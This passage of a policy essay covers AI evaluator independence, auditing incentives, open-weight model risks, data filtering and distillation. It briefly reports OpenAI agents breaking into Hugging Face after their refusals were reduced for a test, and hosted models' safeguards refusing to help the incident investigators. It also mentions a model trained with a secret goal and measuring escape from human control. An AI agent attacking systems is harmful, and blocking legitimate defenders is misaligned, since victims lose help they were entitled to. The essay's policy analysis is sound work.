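Anthropic also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is responsible for model evaluations and adversarial testing. Reports say Anthropic has hired Accenture for this role, but Anthropic's announcement of it doesn't establish whether it pays a fee. A fee may matter less than the rest of their relationship. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to sell Claude to businesses, with about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on it. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't be financially dependent on the company they evaluate. Accenture is too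 large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to keep Claude's reputation high.

### Has METR embarrassed the companies?

Two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR published findings that the company would probably have preferred not to see. In August 2026 Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the confidential version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company considered a higher factor plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97 and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

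METR reviewed the report as part of a larger project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the company's internal data and did about fifteen employee interviews. They looked at test scores, computing power, staffing and the company's use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

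The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The project began before October's agreement limited redactions to narrow categories, and its terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said the missing details could show other developers how to go faster (his post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That danger is real, but the same details are also commercially valuable, and nobody outside the arrangement can tell which concern decided each redaction.

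In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic planned changes in response. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Together with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, these reviews are good evidence that METR doesn't simply tell companies what they want to hear. They are weaker evidence of what METR would do if an honest finding might lead to a developer losing a whole product.

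### Who pays for METR?

Two days after Dario Amodei proposed METR as an evaluator, the writer Kevin Bass accused it of depending on Anthropic's success, writing, "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll" (Bass, 2026). The post drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which didn't verify the claim. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, has also criticised METR's ties to the industry.

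METR, an outside evaluator, is not on the AI companies' payroll. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. However, it accepts large amounts of free tokens (units of model use that companies normally sell). METR promises to limit conflicts of interest and to disclose in its reports any that remain.

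Bass's argument rests on indirect ties through donors. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos cites a Forbes estimate that the shares made up as much as 0.8% of the company, worth more than $7 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit. The couple are the main funders of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Under that earlier name, it supported the research centre where METR began.

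In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had financed. He suspects the money was meant for METR all along but says he can't prove it. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months, so if the $10 million is part of that total, it makes up about a seventh. Losing it would hurt METR but probably wouldn't force it to close.

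Bass's argument doesn't depend on Coefficient Giving, because other METR supporters have also had links to Anthropic. METR's listed supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, and Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main donor, both took part in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares in 2024 from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX. Those purchases don't show what anyone holds now, and a donor with shares doesn't necessarily want a flattering report. But METR's public summary of its rules covers money from developers' employees without mentioning money from developers' investors.

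Personal ties are easier to document. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, and its staff also include former Anthropic employees, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

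He has a point about the standard, but most people who can evaluate frontier models have worked with the people who build them. A rule that excluded all of them would leave an evaluator that is independent but not very useful. It would be more practical to keep people from assessing the work of their friends, partners and former employers.

METR's need for access probably puts more pressure on it than donations do. Anthropic's criteria include operational independence, yet METR can't do this work without the company's data, tokens and goodwill, and Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement. Gyges also notes that METR has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. With a staff that size, METR can investigate a few questions well but can't monitor the whole company.

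### Who should choose and pay the examiner?

Companies in other industries have hired their own examiners, and the best evidence on what happens when they do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the most polluting plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

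Under the new system, the plants no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff repeated a random sample of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the dirtiest plants accounting for most of the reduction. The trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

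Credit ratings also suggest that evaluators may be more lenient when the companies they evaluate pay them. Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did during those years. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose to match. The US commission that investigated the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's had downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006.

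Neither case closely matches AI. METR takes no fee, so a developer can't buy its opinion as a Gujarati plant could buy an auditor's. But the developer can still choose a friendlier evaluator next time, which is how plants kept their auditors compliant. Gujarat also had a legal limit and an instrument that could measure whether a plant exceeded it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI has neither. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Having a second evaluator repeat a measurement is a good check only if both evaluators know what they are measuring.

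### Licensed private evaluators

A regulatory market would use private expertise without letting companies choose the rules. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government sets the required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve them. Each AI company must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. Competition should push regulators to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checks the regulators and withdraws the licences of those that fail.

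Letting companies choose their regulator is also the weak point, because a company may prefer the most lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to catch lenient regulators by checking their results. That works best for frequent, measurable harms. For accidents that are supposed to happen less than once a century, a bad regulator could keep its licence for decades before one revealed the problem.

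*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines what the government should reward. In its model, AI companies race one another and can behave safely or recklessly, while private regulators choose how much effort to put into detecting recklessness. Companies and regulators tend to copy the strategies that have earned the highest payoffs.

Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty each time they catch a reckless company. Good regulators soon make recklessness unprofitable, so companies behave. The regulators then earn no bounties and stop paying for good detection, so recklessness becomes profitable again. The paper recommends paying regulators all the time and withholding the money when the government discovers they missed something they should have caught. Regulators then have a reason to stay alert even when nothing is going wrong.

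This result assumes that the government will learn about enough of the flaws evaluators miss, and that everyone has time to learn from experience. The second assumption is reasonable for ordinary product failures but not for a disaster that nobody survives. Governments would therefore need to test evaluators deliberately, for example by giving them a model with a planted flaw, as Anthropic's researchers did when they trained a version of Claude with a secret goal.

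Like Illinois, California has written AI auditing into law, enacting a framework in September 2026. An earlier Californian bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have had a defence against some lawsuits. Such a defence gives developers a strong reason to seek certification, and to seek it from the least demanding body.

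### Better terms for payment, assignment and publication

Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, which a public body would use to pay evaluators at a fixed rate and buy the tokens they need. Evaluators would then no longer receive fees or free tokens from the developers they assess. Setting the levy as a share of revenue would avoid the fixed cost that makes safety rules hardest on smaller challengers. Evaluators would have to disclose which of their donors own shares in a developer, and refuse new grants from a developer's large shareholders while assessing it.

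The public body should also assign the evaluators, for a term the developer can't cut short. Assigning them at random, as in Gujarat, would be difficult at first because only a handful of groups can do the work, and it takes months to learn how a company trains its models. METR could stay at Anthropic for a year or two while a second evaluator rechecked a sample of its findings, and then another group could take over. Each handover would expose a developer's secrets to more people, and developers already worry that evaluators might carry them to rivals, though METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality and limits the most sensitive information to the researchers directly involved.

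The evaluator could send its full report to a government agency at the same time as the developer, then publish a redacted version by a fixed date. The agency, not the developer, would settle disputes over redactions. Under this arrangement, officials could have read the evidence behind METR's estimate in November and confirmed or disputed it without publishing McCandlish's roadmap. An evaluator at OpenAI could also have passed on what an employee said in confidence without first asking OpenAI to confirm it.

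## Do open models make AI safer or harder to control?

People can examine an open-weight model, alter it and run it in secret without the developer's permission. In July 2026, AI companies argued publicly over whether this freedom makes AI safer.

### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia published on its website.

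Much of the letter concerns cost and competition, but the signatories also claim that open weights make AI safer. They argue that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models about as capable as the attackers', and that if society relies on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one company affects everyone who depends on it.

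The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still think prohibition is the wrong response.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft's later copy of the letter has more than 270 names, but not Anthropic's.

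In Anthropic's reply, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would shield American developers from competition, but it wouldn't stop criminals, since few of them operate through legitimate American businesses.

Amodei asked for three other measures: tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two mainly address his greatest fear, that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's. He says whether the weights are open is irrelevant to that fear, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. Only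 the tests deal directly with what criminals could do with a published model.

The two sides agree on more than the quarrel suggested, since both oppose a ban and want targeted legal action against illicit distillation. They disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants governments to look for the danger before release.

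### Finding flaws and fixing them

The letter's argument that open models allow outside scrutiny is partly right. Some research on how models work requires direct access to their weights, and the British institute AISI uses open models for some of its own research. Open models also let outsiders check a developer's claims without signing an agreement about what to publish, which evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic have to do.

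The signatories compare this with open-source software, but the comparison is weaker for repairs. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of source code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights in this way. The training data might explain a flaw, but none of the 16 notable open releases in Mozilla's 2026 survey came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

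Open weights help more with finding flaws than with fixing them. Even when someone corrects a flaw, each user has to choose to install the new version, and a user who likes the flaw will keep the old one. The developer of a closed model can replace the old version for everybody.

The letter is also right that closed models create single points of failure. During the June shutdown of Mythos and Fable, a company running its own copy of an open model would have carried on. But if thousands of products use the same few open models, a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it. And because nobody can withdraw copies of an open model, criminals can keep using them too.

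### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If a model only repeats what anyone can find in a library or get from another free model, publishing it adds little risk, even if its answers look alarming.

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe how a developer could assess the risks of an open model. They work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and at Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. An assessor starts with a particular harm and the people who might cause it, from ordinary users to groups with as much money and skill as a developer. The assessor then compares what those people can do with existing tools with the most they could do with the new model after altering it. This worst case matters because anyone with enough skill can remove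 an open model's safeguards and share the altered copy. Finally, the assessor asks how well society could prevent or absorb the harm.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a criminal group has a 10% chance of breaking into a hospital's network with existing tools and a 14% chance with a new open model. The model's marginal risk is four percentage points. If each later release adds another four, each increase looks small, but after five releases the group's chance has tripled to 30%. Tse and colleagues warn about this and want developers to review the total increase periodically.

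We can make a rough comparison of this kind for Kimi K3, which AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested together a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 (the best open model for hacking in June) and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In the institutes' earlier tests, only closed models had finished it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies mainly to small organisations with weak security.

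That suggests K3 gave criminals more than they could already get from open models. How much it added beyond closed models is harder to say. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but a criminal using the public versions would face those safeguards. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. For a criminal, the gap between K3 and the closed models is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

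Tse and colleagues would give the heaviest testing to open models that exceed the closed frontier, and much lighter checks to those well below it. This relative standard can't be enough by itself, because when the frontier moves quickly, a model well behind it may still be more dangerous than anything available a year earlier. They also set absolute limits, and say an open model should count as crossing one at a lower capability level than a closed one. Notably, a group that includes an open-weight developer accepts this.

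A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published them. Keeping a model closed for too long also does some harm, but the developer can still publish the weights later. This is a good argument for waiting when the evidence is unclear, provided that somebody uses the time to gather more evidence.

### Attack and defence in software and biology

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also presents Papadatos's objection that this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

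Attackers and software makers can use the same model to look for the same flaws. Software makers have an advantage because one fix can protect every user, but users don't receive a fix as soon as it's written. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla can respond by shipping its fixes sooner, but a hospital with old equipment has fewer options.

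Stout (2026), a legal scholar who favours open models, makes the best case that they help defenders in *Open Models, Closed Minds*. Billions of devices need protection. A $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model is too expensive to use on that scale, but a free local model might be cheap enough to filter phishing messages or review logs. Much of this work doesn't need the most capable model, so defenders would keep most of the benefit if developers withheld only the most dangerous models.

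People cannot be protected from a virus as quickly as software can be patched. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated covid vaccines, as an example of such a defence. An attacker would still have to succeed in a laboratory, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests. But if those barriers fail, people would still need vaccines, even if every defender had the same model.

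Rigorous testing before release can settle only part of such questions, although Amodei says it should settle them. A test can measure how much a model helps a novice with laboratory work, but not how fast a country could produce and distribute a vaccine. The case for publishing weights is therefore much stronger for a model good at finding software flaws than for one good at virology, and a single rule for "dangerous capabilities" would treat the two alike.

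### The Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of open weights often cite what happened after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents they were, describes a log of more than 17,000 actions that its security team had to analyse. The team first sent the log to frontier models through commercial services. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

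Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It says AI helped its team do in hours what would usually take days, and that neither the attackers' data nor the credentials in the log left the company. Hugging Face doesn't name the models that refused. Fortune (2026) identifies the provider only as one of the leading US AI companies, while the deeplearning.ai article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

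This incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct the people they should protect, and that defenders can use an open model instead. It doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall, which would require also counting the attacks they make possible. Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it hosts open models as a business and has the staff and hardware to run a large one at short notice, which a hospital probably lacks. The company says the incident is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

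The incident also weakens one of the letter's claims. The signatories say defenders need models comparable to the attackers', but GLM-5.2, which was months behind the frontier, was good enough to reconstruct an attack by OpenAI's models.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), points out that the attack came from closed models whose refusals OpenAI had reduced for a test. Keeping the weights private did not prevent it. The firm suggests tiered access, in which closed developers would give vetted professionals fewer restrictions and hold them accountable. This access would have helped Hugging Face's investigators if they had enrolled beforehand, but they would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company and trust it not to withdraw the service during an emergency.

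### Building safety into the weights

A developer could publish weights more safely if the model had never learned the dangerous material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that this looks promising because models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage of training, and that knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards.

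O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), which is small by current standards. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern biological threats, and in some versions a small AI classifier then selected which of those to remove. The strictest version used the keyword list alone, removing about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

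O'Brien and colleagues then asked the models multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On subjects outside biology, they did about as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining.

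These results are impressive, but O'Brien and colleagues note that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and they expect that an attacker's main difficulty would be assembling good training material. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it along with the question. None of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood every attack. The questions tested knowledge of facts, not the ability to guide someone through an experiment. The method also may not work as well on a model hundreds of times larger, such as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

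Later work is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds filtering more effective against broad fields of knowledge than against narrow behaviours. *No Safe Dose* (2026) examined image generators, where the aim is to prevent a kind of output rather than hide a set of facts. A model trained only on safe pictures still produced unsafe images in 16.6% of tests, and further training on safe pictures alone raised the rate to 25.3%. A possible explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues offered before this result appeared, is that precise facts come from a few documents that a developer can remove, whereas a tendency such as rudeness can emerge from almost anything in the training data.

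Filtering also denies honest users the removed knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) accepts that this makes dual-use subjects hard to handle, but argues that filtering is safer while later safeguards remain weak. It suggests that a closed developer could give the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. An open developer can't restrict access this way, because anyone who gets the unfiltered weights can pass them on.

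Open models can probably do without knowledge of the most dangerous parts of virology, which few people need. Leaving out knowledge of hacking would be a much greater loss. For example, a version of GLM-5.2 without any knowledge of cyberattacks would have been of little use to Hugging Face.

### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models determines how much time the world has to prepare before a new ability becomes freely available. Besides Epoch AI and Mozilla, AISI (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*) and Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) give recent estimates of this lag.

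| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index that combines many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model completes half the time | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro; 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

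The estimates differ partly because they measure different skills. Open models trail closed ones by less in general ability than in hacking. Within hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on short tasks but nearly seven months behind on long attacks.

Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model towards a test they have seen, even unintentionally. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi expected the model to do better on benchmarks than in practice and guessed that it was about six months behind.

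Timing also affects the result, because the lag shrinks on the day a strong open model appears and grows again until the next one. There is no clear trend across the estimates. Epoch AI's general figure was about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, while AISI's figure for hacking fell from between six and ten months in 2025. (Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its estimate agrees with Epoch AI's.)

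All these figures compare released models. Anthropic had Mythos in February and withheld it until June, so the lag behind what the leading companies have in-house is longer. The lag is longer still for anyone without a data centre. Kimi K3's weights take about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for running the model lists at least 64 AI chips. On the general index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below it.

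For now, well-funded groups are best able to misuse the largest open models. Most other users rent access from a hosting company, which can monitor them and close their accounts much as the developer of a closed model can. But this protection doesn't last, because smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match frontier models within a year of their release.

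### Rules for closed developers only

A rule that keeps a dangerous ability out of closed models, but doesn't apply to open ones, delays that ability by roughly the time open models lag behind closed ones. The White House's voluntary tests have this weakness, and a slowdown agreed only by the leading closed developers would have it too.

A lag of a few months can help defenders. AISI describes it as a window in which those with access to the best closed models can prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. Project Glasswing used this window by giving selected organisations early use of Mythos. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, the window that opened with Mythos in April 2026 would close by about November. AISI cautions that it can't predict from its results whether open models will repeat the recent jumps at the frontier. A window of this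 length would be of little help with a biological threat that takes years to defend against.

The rule could also shorten the lag between closed and open models. Suppose a law made closed developers wait 90 days before each release but exempted open developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind, so a similar open model could arrive only days after the closed model it matched. The wait would probably slow open developers too, because they learn from closed models once those are on sale. But closed developers could reasonably complain that they were losing customers for a small gain in safety. After K3 appeared, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick suggested that open models might make the government question its reviews of American models (Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*).

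### The distillation dispute

Amodei hopes to lengthen the lag by stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer collects huge numbers of answers from a rival's model and uses them to train its own. He says distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch and can bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones despite the limits on chips.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable through a platform designed to avoid detection. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Anthropic had earlier reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

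Distillation probably helped K3, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for the model's strength. Fable had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot announced K3, so its answers could have influenced little beyond the last stages of training. thezvi thinks distillation clearly contributed but explains far from all of K3's strength, and attributes much of the improvement to the model's size. If that is right, a successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen the lag only temporarily.

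Amodei and the letter's signatories both say they want targeted legal and commercial measures, so the dispute is about where to draw the line. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, and small companies learn from the outputs of large ones. Stout would draw the line at access. The misconduct Kratsios alleged was fraud against a company's service, and that company can see suspicious accounts and payments long before a regulator could. Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is the strongest legal claim in most cases, though a contract doesn't bind people who never agreed to it.

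Policing fraudulent accounts would protect closed developers without stopping anyone from publishing weights. A general ban on learning from another model's outputs would also protect leading developers from competitors who had done nothing dishonest.

### Would universal testing amount to a ban?

Amodei's proposal would apply the same test to open and closed models, but the results could differ. If a closed model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, its developer might still pass by showing that it blocks such requests and monitors users. The developer of an equally capable open model couldn't rely on those protections, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. If the law required reliable safeguards, it would in effect ban the release of any open model with that ability.

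This ban would have a real safety reason, but the threshold would determine whether it covered only models with the dangerous ability. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but says AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone. If the threshold were low enough to catch models that merely compete with Claude or ChatGPT, critics would be right to call the ban gatekeeping.

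An open developer would also have ways to pass a mandatory test. It could filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, and the test would give it a strong reason to do so. For hacking, it could release the model in stages, as Tse and colleagues describe Z.ai doing with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tried the model first, other users then got access through Z.ai's service, and the weights came last. This gave defenders time, though Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 remained capable of serious attacks. A regulator could require a similar delay and let the developer publish the weights once the most exposed software was secure.

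Testing an open model properly costs more than testing a closed one, because the assessor has to consider what the model could do after people modify it. But the developer doesn't have to pay for the testing. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model and four days before the weights were due. They ran only a selection of their tests, and neither could have delayed the release even if the results had been alarming.

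The best open models are Chinese, which is a harder problem. An American testing law could stop Amazon from publishing the weights of Ergo, which is about six months behind the frontier, but it could not stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is only three months behind. American officials could penalise Moonshot or the companies that host its models, but people elsewhere would still download them. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might agree to limits on biological weapons because an engineered virus would threaten it too. Z.ai's staged release suggests that at least one Chinese developer is willing to hold back weights for safety reasons, although so far it decides for itself when to publish.

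## How could an open community act as guardian?

Z.ai alone decided to release GLM-5.3 in stages, and it could decide differently next time. Supporters of community stewardship would rather give such decisions to the people who build a model, use it or are affected by it. These groups differ in how far they can enforce a decision.

### Maintainers, users and the public

The developers who maintain a shared project decide what goes into its official version. Users and hosting platforms set norms for what people may do with a model, mostly through licences and hosting rules. A representative public is a sample of ordinary people asked for their views, so far often by an AI company.

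| Community | Who decides | Who can enforce | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers of a project | People with permission to change the official version | The same people, but only over that version | Employers, foundations or the maintainers themselves |
| Users and platforms | Whoever writes the licence or runs the site | A court, if the licensor sues; the platform, on its own site | The platform, and whoever brings the lawsuit |
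| A consulted public | Participants vote, but the organiser picks the questions | Whoever controls the model | The organiser, usually a company or donor |

### BLOOM and its licence

In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, released an open-weight language model called BLOOM. The researchers were worried about misuse, so they published it under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). This kind of licence lets anyone use and modify a model but forbids particular uses. BLOOM's licence, for example, bans using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the restrictions too.

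*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argues that behavioural use licences make responsible use legally enforceable and let each developer decide how others may reuse its work. About 40,000 software and model repositories had adopted one by the end of 2023, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). A follow-up, *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025), found that just under 650,000 of the 1.7 million Hugging Face models it examined had a licence. Of those, 12.1% had a RAIL-type licence and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source one.

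To enforce BLOOM's licence, somebody has to discover the misuse, trace it to BLOOM and identify the culprit. McDuff and colleagues, who favour these licences, call the tools for tracking violations "severely lacking". Watermarks in a model's output might help eventually, but a group of academics has less time and money to search for offenders than a large company does. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights. A RAIL licence may persuade a law-abiding company to avoid a forbidden use, but it will hardly deter a gang already planning to break into a hospital's network.

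The licences also show which harms developers have in mind. McDuff and colleagues ran a website where people could build their own RAIL licence from a menu of clauses, and analysed 308 of these licences. Users often chose clauses against disinformation but seldom those about warfare, injury or death, probably because they found it hard to imagine a text generator causing such harm. A community that writes its own rules may therefore overlook the disasters that lawmakers worry about most.

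Many open-source developers reject such restrictions because they believe anyone should be free to run software for any purpose. So the open community doesn't agree on whether it should be a guardian at all.

### Platforms and foundations

A hosting platform can enforce a rule without going to court, because it can remove the file. In June 2022 Hugging Face restricted and then disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board. But people had already copied the model, and it stayed available elsewhere.

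Hugging Face lets publishers gate a model, requiring users to share their contact details and accept terms before downloading it. Some publishers approve each request by hand. Meta used its own application form for the first LLaMA model in February 2023, and somebody leaked the weights within about a week. Because a single dishonest user can leak the weights, a gate is better suited to a short delay than to a permanent restriction.

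A foundation can hold a shared project so that no single company controls it. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that gets much of its money from corporate members, does this for several AI projects. In December 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project to the Linux Foundation's new Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. The new foundation has since taken in more projects, including the four covered in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools* (Deutscher, 2026).

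This arrangement makes it harder for one company to change a common standard to suit itself. But incumbents are among the members who fund the foundation, and they have handed over the tools around their models while keeping the model weights.

### Many eyes and the xz backdoor

Open-source developers often argue that when everyone can read a program, somebody will notice its flaws. A 2024 attack on xz, a data-compression tool included in most versions of Linux, was a hard test of this "many eyes" argument.

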